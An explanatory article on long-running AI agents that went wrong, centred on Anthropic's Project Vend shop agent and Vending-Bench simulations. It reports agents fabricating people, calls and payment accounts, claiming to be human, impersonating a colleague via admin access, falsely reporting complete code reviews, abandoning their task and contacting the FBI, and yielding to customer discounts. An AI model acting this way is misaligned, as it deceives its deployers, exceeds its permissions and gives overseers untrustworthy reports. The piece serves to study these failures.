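# Long-running AI agents that behaved unexpectedly: case studies and what they show

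## How a long-running agent works and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next step. Depending on the tools, it can search the web, send email, edit files, run programs or spend money. The first agents worked for minutes while the person who made the request watched. Since 2025, companies and individuals have also left agents to work for days, weeks or months, in one session or in many sessions linked by saved notes. Some of these deployments went wrong unexpectedly. In two of the best-known cases, both from 2025, an agent ran a small office shop for the AI company Anthropic in an experiment named Project Vend, and a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database.

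People use "long-running" to mean several things. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes three: a model that reasons through many dependent steps, a process that runs for days, and an agent that keeps its memory from one task to the next. Real deployments usually combine them.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. Ordinary software called the scaffold surrounds the model and holds the instructions, tools, memory and checks. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer it is running on and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold carries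 out any tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. One user instruction can set off hundreds of cycles.

The model keeps nothing from one cycle to the next. At step 400, it works only from the text the scaffold supplies at that step, which includes its own earlier output as well as the tool results. A mistake made at step 12 therefore appears in the input at step 13 like any other part of the history.

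Every cycle adds text to the prompt, but a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Bolin notes that this limit covers what the model writes as well as what it reads. An agent that runs a shop for a month accumulates more text than fits in the window.

### When the history gets too long

Trouble can start well before the context window is full. An early public case came in February 2023, when Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes an exchange in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the user's phone was faulty. After a week of testing, Microsoft published a *The new Bing & Edge* post on the lessons so far. It blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about which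 question it was answering. It also said that the model sometimes took on the user's tone, which has more to do with provocation than with session length. In a follow-up *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft set a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply, and had users clear the context after each session. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* soon reported a rise to six turns per session and 60 per day. Neither of Microsoft's posts gives figures for how errors rose with session length, so the diagnosis is best read as an informed opinion from people who could see the logs.

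A long job can produce more text than an agent's context window can hold, and Anthropic's developer documentation lists three ways to handle this. In compaction, the model writes a summary of the history and the scaffold replaces the history with it; Codex does this automatically past a set length. The scaffold can also delete old tool results and keep only a record that each call took place. Or the agent can save notes outside the window and reread them later. The shop agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had note-taking tools for information such as its cash balance because the full history would have overwhelmed the window.

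All three methods require guessing what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these choices as irreversible and says they can lead to failures. Its remedy is a complete log, stored outside the context window, that the agent can search. That seems sensible, though it only helps when the agent has a reason to search it. Osmani describes instructions losing detail in the same way, because a scaffold summarises the original goal, then summarises the summary, and leaves something out each time.

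### How one false note can last a week

Suppose an agent runs a small shop and starts every morning by reading its notes. On Monday it emails a wholesaler to ask the price of two cases of cola and gets no reply. In its notes for the day, it writes "Cola: two cases ordered, arriving Thursday," although it has ordered nothing. The email that would prove this is in Monday's log, which is outside the context window by Tuesday.

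On Tuesday a customer asks for cola, and the agent, having read the note, promises it for Thursday. The history now contains two statements that cola is coming, but the second is based only on the first. On Wednesday the shelf is empty, but the agent doesn't reorder because the history shows a delivery on its way. That evening it writes "cola order confirmed, customers informed" in its summary. When nothing arrives on Thursday, the agent might search its sent mail and find that it never placed the order. Or it might write "cola delivery delayed", which explains the empty shelf without correcting the mistake, and then complain to the wholesaler on Friday.

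The example is made up, but researchers have measured something close to each step. Monday's mistake, treating a question as a fact, resembles a result in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an audit of what personal assistant agents save about their users. The agents had recorded as confirmed 86 to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for agents' memory systems, found that fabrications build up as a system extracts and updates its memories, and then pass into its answers. The note's survival on Thursday resembles a result in *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which followed incorrect claims through a memory that a model rewrote at every step. The errors persisted even though new observations contradicted them. *KEEPER* traced this in a single run, which shows that it happens but not how often.

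*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. (A run is one continuous deployment or simulation.) In 72% of them, the history contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. When something did flag a problem, the agents usually made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, much like "delivery delayed". No response fully removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, and no one checked whether humans agreed with its annotations. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed. The runs were short, typically a few dozen steps or fewer. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand,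 also found long gaps between mistakes and their discovery. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was impossible.

### What a small error rate adds up to

A simple calculation shows why length alone is a worry. Let the chance of a serious error be 0.1% at each step, and let the steps be independent. The chance of getting through one step safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 5,000 is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7%. So the chance of at least one serious error is

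1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making an error at each step, independent of the other steps, it would make five errors on average in a 5,000-step run. The chance that it has made no errors drops below one half after 693 steps. To keep the chance of any error in the full run under 10%, the error rate would have to be about one in 47,000 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of calculation assumes the same accuracy at every step, independence between steps, and no correction of mistakes. They then show that the first two assumptions fail. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They edited the history to control how many of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history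 contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. That is encouraging, but the dictionary stayed in view throughout the test. In a long-running agent, the email that would refute a false note may no longer be in the context window.

Correcting errors matters at least as much as avoiding them. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that rises to about 60%, even though the error rate is the same. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent that notices and corrects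 its errors can outlast one that makes fewer but doesn't notice them.

It is not yet known whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results from the evaluation organisation METR roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord withdrew that view and concluded that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's success curves are not enough to establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an older release of METR's data, they suggest that the risk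 rises for five frontier models, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a newer release, the result depends on where the human completion times came from.

Not every error is serious. A shop agent mostly looks things up and answers people, and it can correct a wrong answer. If only 20 of the 5,000 steps could do lasting harm, the same 0.1% error rate would give about a 2% chance of an error in at least one of them. But one of those 20 may be the command that wipes a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on. Judging a deployment's risk therefore requires knowing which steps cannot be undone, as well as how many steps there are.

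### What counts as unexpected

Some failure is to be expected over thousands of steps, so "unexpected" needs a narrower meaning here. An agent's behaviour is unexpected if the deployer (the person or company that set the agent to work) did not ask for it, did not foresee it and would have stopped it given the chance. The last condition excludes welcome surprises, such as one in Project Vend. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders, the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service to its customers, which Anthropic lists among the things the agent did well.

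Foresight is the hardest of the three to judge because deployers seldom write down in advance what they expect. Even a rule against an action shows only that someone thought the action was possible, not that they expected it.

Two of the three kinds of failure are fabrication and over-compliance. Fabrication means stating something made up as fact, whether or not the model meant to deceive. For a time, the shop agent told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software tasks, divides fabrication into narrower types, including claims about actions the agent never took, successes it never had and files that do not exist. Over-compliance means giving people what they ask for against the deployer's interests or instructions. The shop agent had been told to make a profit, but customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods.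 Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

Overreach is an action beyond what the agent was asked or permitted to do. Wang and colleagues retell a case from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The case involves two kinds of failure, because the overreach left the agent with a false belief that lasted to the end.

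### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what is known about such cases comes from developers' own reports, such as the one on Project Vend. The developer has the full logs and knows the set-up, but it also chooses which excerpts to publish. Users' posts appear quickly and often include screenshots, but a user sees only one side of the exchange, seldom sees the scaffold's instructions, and may be writing in anger. Public logs let outsiders check a claim against the original text, though reading them takes patience. Simulations, in which software stands in for some or all of the outside world, are the only source that can readily show how often a behavior occurs, because researchers can start the same agent from the same point many times. However, real suppliers and customers may not behave like the simulated ones. Press accounts can add a company's reply or an interview, but they have to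 be short and usually keep the strangest line.

An agent's account of its own conduct needs separate treatment in any kind of record, because it is also model output and the model can fabricate there as easily as anywhere else. In its notes, Anthropic's shop agent described a meeting with the company's security staff that never took place. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

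People can misjudge which agent did what even when they have a complete log. In one public collection of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which a content filter had cut off the agent that directed the others. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs, mostly the one that browsed the web.

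## Anthropic's shop agent, spring 2025: losses and a claim to be human

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had built the test, and the next step was a shop with real stock and customers. Anthropic hosted the shop in its San Francisco office, and its staff were the customers. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed "Claudius" to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. For about a month, it ran the shop, which consisted of a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

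### What the agent knew about its shop

Anthropic published part of Claudius's instructions, which make it the owner of a vending machine. It must make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. It has a name, an email address, a starting balance and a "home office" that doubles as the main storeroom. Each slot in the machine holds about ten of a product, and the storeroom holds about 30. The instructions explicitly identify Claudius as a digital agent and include the option of having humans at Andon Labs restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee.

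The agent could keep notes, search the web, change prices at the checkout, exchange messages with customers, and write to Andon for labour or to wholesalers for stock. Anthropic told it that it could sell more than snacks and drinks, and customers soon began asking for other products.

Claudius had some false beliefs about this arrangement. Its email tool could not send real email, and nobody told it that Andon staff were playing the wholesaler. Lewis-Kraus explains in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, that Andon's staff received the agent's messages to wholesalers first, as a precaution. Anthropic's diagram of the project shows retailers delivering the goods, so Andon seems to have been an intermediary between the agent and the real sellers, acting as both supplier and hired help. Anthropic had also told Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was using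 Slack, a workplace messaging service.

At least some of this had a sensible reason, since it kept a faulty agent from writing to real companies. But an agent could find contradictions by comparing its instructions with what it saw, and Anthropic says Claudius did.

### Where the money went

The shop started with $1,000 and lost between a fifth and a quarter of it. TIME, which received the results from Anthropic before publication, reports a final figure of just under $800. The blog AI Weirdness describes a graph of the shop's net worth that falls steadily from $1,000, levels off, climbs slowly from $850 to $900, then drops sharply to $750. According to Lewis-Kraus, sales of underpriced tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. A 17% fall from $900 leaves $747, so this is very probably the sharp drop on the graph.

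As a joke, an employee asked the shop for a cube of tungsten, a surprisingly heavy metal, and colleagues joined in. TIME reports that Claudius ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic says Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so potentially high-margin items sold for less than they had cost. The Decoder attributes the final sharp drop to an attempt to boost sales, but Anthropic's caption attributes it to the cubes.

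Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The $85 profit would have covered more than a third of the shop's eventual losses. When a customer pointed out that few people would pay $3.00 for a Coke Zero that was free from the staff fridge next door, Claudius didn't change the price. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

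Sources differ on how Claudius used a Venmo account it had invented. Anthropic says Claudius told customers to pay into it, which would lose the shop income. Lewis-Kraus says Claudius itself made payments to it, which would spend money the shop already had, and that this contributed to its cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version is safer to rely on because the company had the records. Neither source gives an amount. A payment to a nonexistent account would normally fail, unless the invented name happened to belong to a stranger.

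Claudius also handed out many discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus adds that employees made up codes, and that one of them got 100% off. One employee asked why the shop offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

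### Was the agent too helpful?

The discounts fit Anthropic's suspicion that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave way to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's objection that somebody else had a discount code. The same tendency could explain why Claudius agreed with the employee who criticised the discounts, then resumed them a few days later for people who wanted them.

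Agreeableness explains other mistakes less well. An agent that agreed to everything would have sold the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and made a profit, and it would have taken the hint about the Coke Zero. The agent also invented a payment account, which helped nobody.

Claudius did turn down requests for methamphetamine and broadswords, and it refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Training presumably taught the model to recognise dangerous requests, and a request for a 20% discount doesn't look dangerous. If so, Anthropic's explanation is too broad, and the agent was weak specifically against requests that seemed harmless but cost the shop money.

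A memory failure could also explain why the discounts returned, and Anthropic lists memory among the substantial challenges of this first attempt. If Claudius never wrote down its decision to end discounts, or wrote it somewhere it didn't look, the decision would have been missing from its prompt when the next customer asked. The prompt from that moment would show whether this happened. If the decision was there and Claudius issued a code anyway, that points to over-compliance.

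The agent may have sold some items below cost simply because it couldn't see what it had paid for them. For the project's second phase, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that this information was always visible, which suggests that in spring it sometimes wasn't. After watching newer models do the job, the company still suspected helpfulness training as a cause.

The customers were partly to blame. Anthropic's employees know how models go wrong, and they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. On the podcast Latent Space, Andon's founders discussed why real humans are "out of distribution" for simulated agents, which roughly means unlike anything the agents have met before. Customers who treat the shop as a game are even more unfamiliar. Customers who weren't testing Claudius might have paid full price, and the same model would have looked like a better shopkeeper.

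### 31 March and 1 April

The events that made Claudius famous took less than two days. Everything public about them comes from Anthropic and Andon, directly or through reporters. Lewis-Kraus first visited the office in May, after they were over. Anthropic's account mostly gives parts of the day instead of clock times, so only some events can be timed to the hour.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Andon had no such person. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius sent replies that Anthropic describes as "quite irked" and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

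Lewis-Kraus almost certainly describes the same quarrel, though without mentioning Sarah. Several customers had complained about orders that never arrived. Claudius wrote to Andon's management about the "concerning behavior" and unprofessional tone of the employee who was meant to be helping, and said that it might look for another provider. It also claimed to have phoned Andon's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon, replied that it had hallucinated the call and that Andon didn't have a main office. Claudius answered that it had been to Andon's headquarters in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

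According to Anthropic, Claudius made the Evergreen Terrace claim during the overnight exchanges and said the visit was to sign its first contract with Andon. TIME gives the house number as 732 and says the episode began on the eve of 31 March, but Anthropic's account is first-hand. If the two accounts describe one quarrel, the invented contacts became more physical, from a conversation to a phone call to a visit. Anthropic writes that the agent then seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human".

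On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic published a screenshot of one such message, which AI Weirdness transcribes. In it the agent apologises to an employee named Connor for being hard to find, describes its location and outfit, and says that it will be there until 10:30 AM. It probably wrote the message before then, but the record gives no more precise time. The apology suggests that Connor had said he couldn't find the agent. The transcribed message doesn't show what he wrote, so he may have been confused or playing along. His wording matters because asking where the agent was standing could have prompted it to answer as if it had a body.

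Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a delivery. Anthropic reported that Claudius became alarmed at the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Its email tool could not send real email, so it presumably delivered none of them.

At some point that day, Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened. In it, Claudius learned that, as an April Fools' joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a real person. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, then went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

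### What might have set it off

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered. It notes that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, including the use of Slack instead of email.

An agent that discovers it was given false information about one thing has some reason to doubt the rest, and the company Claudius turned against was in fact playing a role. But Claudius had been given the false information when the shop opened, more than two weeks earlier, so only discovering it could explain the timing, and Anthropic doesn't say when that happened. The order of events also fits this explanation poorly, because the trouble began when Claudius invented a conversation and defended it against someone who was telling the truth. Nor would learning that its email was really Slack give Claudius a reason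 to claim it was wearing a blazer. One could tell from the log whether Claudius made the discovery before it invented the conversation with Sarah. If it did, it would be worth rerunning the experiment with truthful instructions.

A false belief carried forward in the agent's history better explains why the trouble lasted. Once the conversation with Sarah was in that history, the model could treat it as fact, like the cola order in the made-up example earlier. When Andon denied the conversation, the model had to write a reply consistent with both the record and the denial, and calling the employee unreliable met that requirement. The same belief might explain the missing orders, though this is a guess because no account connects the two. If the agent treated restocking as already arranged with Sarah, it wouldn't have arranged it with anyone real.

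We also don't know whether the belief persisted through the agent's notes. Anthropic mentions the notes only at the end of the episode, when describing the meeting with security. The agent may never have mentioned Sarah in its notes, and she may have remained only in the recent history that the model could still see. The notes from 31 March would show whether she was in them. Deleting her from the history and restarting the agent from that point would show how much its later behavior depended on her.

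False records do not usually lead an agent to claim to be human. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a later Andon agent, Vendo, that took orders from about 25 journalists at Fortune before a conference. Overwhelmed by requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before, so the goods barely arrived in time. Lichtenberg does not report that Vendo argued with an imaginary colleague or claimed to have a body. Vendo ran a year later on a different set-up, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something besides false records contributed to the shop agent's claim to be human.

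The agent may have been playing a role when it claimed to be human. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation based on how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns to simulate the people and characters who appear in it. Further training then refines one character, the helpful assistant. Because many of the characters the model draws on are human, it sometimes simulates the assistant as a literal human. The paper's examples include the shop agent's claim about the blazer and claims by OpenAI's o3, which sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and made mistakes copying from the screen.

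Claudius's instructions probably contributed to its claim to be human. They gave it a name, a business and a home office, and nearly everyone in the training text who has those things and quarrels with a supplier is a person who can sign a contract and wear a tie. The address seems to have come from the same process. The agent needed a location for a building that didn't exist, and produced one of the best-known addresses in fiction. Only one sentence in the instructions said that it was a digital agent. AI Weirdness compares language models to improvising actors, who follow their instructions only while that is the most likely next line. By the morning of 1 April, a night of arguing about phone calls and visits may have influenced the agent's next line more than that sentence did.

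This explains what Claudius claimed but not when, because it had been playing a shop owner since the first day. Later research by Anthropic suggests how to investigate the timing. The researchers had three models with publicly available weights play 275 characters and recorded the activity inside each model. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. When the researchers artificially pushed a model's activity away from the assistant, some models invented human backstories and claimed years of professional experience. Models also drifted in that direction on their own, mainly in therapy-like conversations and when users pressed them about their own nature. Conversations about coding kept them close to the assistant.

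Anthropic's employees pressed Claudius about its nature only after it had claimed to have a body, so their questions did not start the episode, though they may have worsened the alarm that followed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not one of the three models the researchers tested, and they did not test anything like shopkeeping, but the method should still be usable. Anthropic could feed the log from those two days back into the model and measure, message by message, how far it had moved from the assistant role. If the drift began before Claudius invented Sarah, the invention was a symptom of it. If the drift began only after Andon denied that she existed, inventing her was an ordinary fabrication, and the argument that followed drew the model into playing a human.

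The date may also have influenced the model. Anthropic reports one episode of this kind in the whole month, and it peaked and ended on 1 April. A model's training data includes many April Fools' pranks, so seeing that date in a prompt could make odd behaviour more likely, even if the model never wrote that it was joking. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was an April Fools' joke, but doesn't explain how it knows. A prank by the staff is much easier to rule out than an effect of the date on the model.

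Sarah appeared on 31 March, which counts against the idea that April Fools' Day set off the behaviour, but not decisively. If the scaffold gave the time in UTC, the agent's date changed to 1 April at 5 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco. Anthropic doesn't say which time zone the scaffold used, or whether it gave the agent a date at all. A stronger objection is that the behaviour doesn't resemble a prank. It started with a staff complaint, and people who are joking don't usually write to security repeatedly. The Decoder also reports that Claudius produced its April Fools' story only after somebody or something had mentioned the date, whereas Anthropic says only that the agent eventually realised what day it was. Rerunning the episode with a date in May would test whether the date mattered. If the agent claimed to be wearing a blazer just as often, the date did not start the behaviour.

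On the present evidence, the most plausible account is that Claudius started with a false belief, took on the role of a human while defending it in an argument, and then used April Fool's Day as a way out. The false belief may not have needed a special trigger, since Claudius had already invented a payment account, and inventing a colleague is the same kind of error. The difference on 31 March was perhaps the night-long dispute that followed, in which Claudius added another detail each time it was contradicted. But this is a judgement from a short and selective record, and a few pages of the log could show it to be wrong.

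### How it ended

The recovery is at least as hard to explain. Claudius invented a meeting with security, and never discovered that Sarah did not exist. The invented meeting reconciled the agent's claims to be a person with its instructions, which said that it was digital, and so led it to the right conclusion. A different invention, such as a meeting at which security confirmed that Claudius was a new member of staff, could have led it to the wrong one.

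Or the note may have had little to do with why the model stopped claiming to be human. The strangest messages could have dropped out of its context window at around the same time, leaving the usual orders and stock levels. To find out, researchers could check exactly what text was in the context when the claims stopped, then restart the model from the emails to security, once with the invented meeting and once without.

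The agent still did not run the shop well after it returned to normal. The 17% loss came on a day in April, so no earlier than April 1, the day of the blazer claim. No account gives a financial cost for the identity episode.

Nearly all of these tests involve restarting the agent from a saved point and changing one thing. This works only for the first message or so with a real shop. Once the agent writes something different from what it wrote in 2025, the replies from Backlund, Connor and the others no longer fit, and the experimenters have to make up new ones.

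## The same job in simulation: how often shop agents break down

Anthropic's shop agent ran one shop for about a month, so its losses and false claims may have been typical of the model or just bad luck. Repeated simulations can help tell which. Shortly before the real shop opened, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with five runs planned for each.

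### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It can search the web, read and send email, and check its bank balance and storeroom. A second agent, standing in for a hired person, fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices on request. To buy stock, the main agent finds a wholesaler online and emails an order, and the goods arrive a few days later. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies from real information about the companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, variety, weekday, season and weather.

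At each step the model's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, roughly 20,000 words, though it can save unlimited notes. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is the total of its cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at cost price. An agent that did nothing would lose only the daily fees.

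For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played it once, for five hours, with the same tools. These were the results for that person and four of the better-known models, all of them now long out of date:

| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end, day 67 |
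| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet's average combines two different outcomes. Three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500 and two did not. Since the worst run finished at $476, the three good runs must have averaged about $3,370. In the best one, the agent tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the human never noticed. With the same instructions and starting money, the model could also fail to sell anything.

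Other models varied in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days without a sale. Five runs are enough to show that a model is unreliable, but too few to measure its failure rate precisely. Sonnet had two poor runs in five, so its underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The human player thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. They may well be right, but they were guessing from a single run.

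### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most failures began with a small mistake, when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. After placing the order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it told the second agent to fill the machine, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The second agent reported an error because it had nothing to load. The first agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

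In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake and then another. It believed the business would end after ten days without a sale, but the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. As its imagined deadline approached, it searched for emergency contacts at a support team that did not exist, wrote to an "Executive Team", and at message 245 announced that the business was closing. The announcement had no effect in the simulation, which kept charging the $2 fee. The agent thought this was theft, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI to report "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

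When the agent received an automatic reminder to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to the police. Its later replies were written as a federal crime record and then as a proclamation by the universe that the business could not physically exist. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply. The agent still had $476 by its own count, more than enough to keep trading.

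Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, checked its storeroom once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that a supplier named Adrian Everett had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods arrived later, but the agent didn't check again. It wrote to Everett every day, first threatening legal action in 30 days and then shortening the notice until, at message 1,460, it gave him one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50: a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. The agent added these amounts correctly, but it based the claim on its mistaken belief that the goods had never arrived.

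Some failures were quieter. After a similar misunderstanding, o3-mini's worst run ended with about 1,300 messages in which the agent described its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and was still asking for something to do more than 700 messages later. It then began to write about itself in the third person, as a listless agent checking its inbox. In the story, the agent noticed the date on an email and realised that the goods might have come. After writing this, it had the machine restocked and made some sales.

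### Did the agents fail when their memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing length of the history fed to the model cannot be the only explanation for the breakdowns. In their abstract they go further and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits at all. For each of the nine models, they compared the average day on which the 30,000-token memory filled with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

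The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only nine pairs of averages, and one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is far from the rest. Its sales stopped on day 25 and its memory filled on day 111. Its average and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Without that model, the other eight pairs give a correlation of 0.81. That correlation doesn't show that a full memory causes failure, either. Some models use fewer messages per simulated day, so both dates tend to be later for them.

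The dates themselves are more useful, because if long input were the trouble, sales should falter while the history is still growing, and Sonnet's usually did not. But once the memory is full, older messages start to drop out, and an agent that fails weeks later may have forgotten something it needed. The comparison is therefore evidence against overlong input as the main cause, but it does not rule out forgetting. To test for forgetting, researchers would have to check in each run whether the facts that would have corrected the agent were still in its memory when it went wrong.

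### Newer models: fewer meltdowns, slower growth

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the model can see 69,000 tokens at a time.

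In February 2026 Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August the top score was $11,182, for Claude Opus 5, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure is a calculation, not a person's score on the test.

Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model scored $2,992 at its maximum reasoning setting and $5,787 at a lower one, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for the older Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the failures, none of which resembles the report to the FBI. The agent sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often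 left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

Andon Labs suspects that forgetting was partly to blame. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its context window faster and compacted its history more than twice as often. This is a guess, since extra reasoning can change a model's decisions in other ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the pattern did not repeat in Fable 5, the next Claude model Andon tested, which scored about the same at every setting.

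Weaker models still break down outright. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through a similar simulated year, five times each, with phishing emails, machine faults and delayed orders. A run ended early if losses reached $500 or if the agent went 20 days without a successful order. Of the 50 runs, 28 lasted the year. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished every run, and three finished none. One of those three was GPT-4o, which had also done badly in the 2025 test.

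Profit alone would have hidden some of these breakdowns. A model called Hy3 Preview averaged $1,555 in profit, twice as much as Kimi K2.6, but finished only one of its five runs because its agents stopped placing orders. Kimi finished all five. Opus 4.6 also finished every run, but its results still varied. Its average profit was $2,834, with a 95% confidence interval from $824 to $4,844.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how agents' daily earnings changed over the year in a version of the simulation without incidents. Kimi K2.6's earnings fell from $5.89 a day in the first 90 days to $2.86 in the last 90, as it waited more and restocked less. GPT-5.4's rose from $5.69 to $7.67. Each decision starts from a fresh prompt with at most eight summaries of recent events, so a growing history cannot explain Kimi's decline. The short memory may still have contributed, because the agent can't look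 back at how it worked when business was good.

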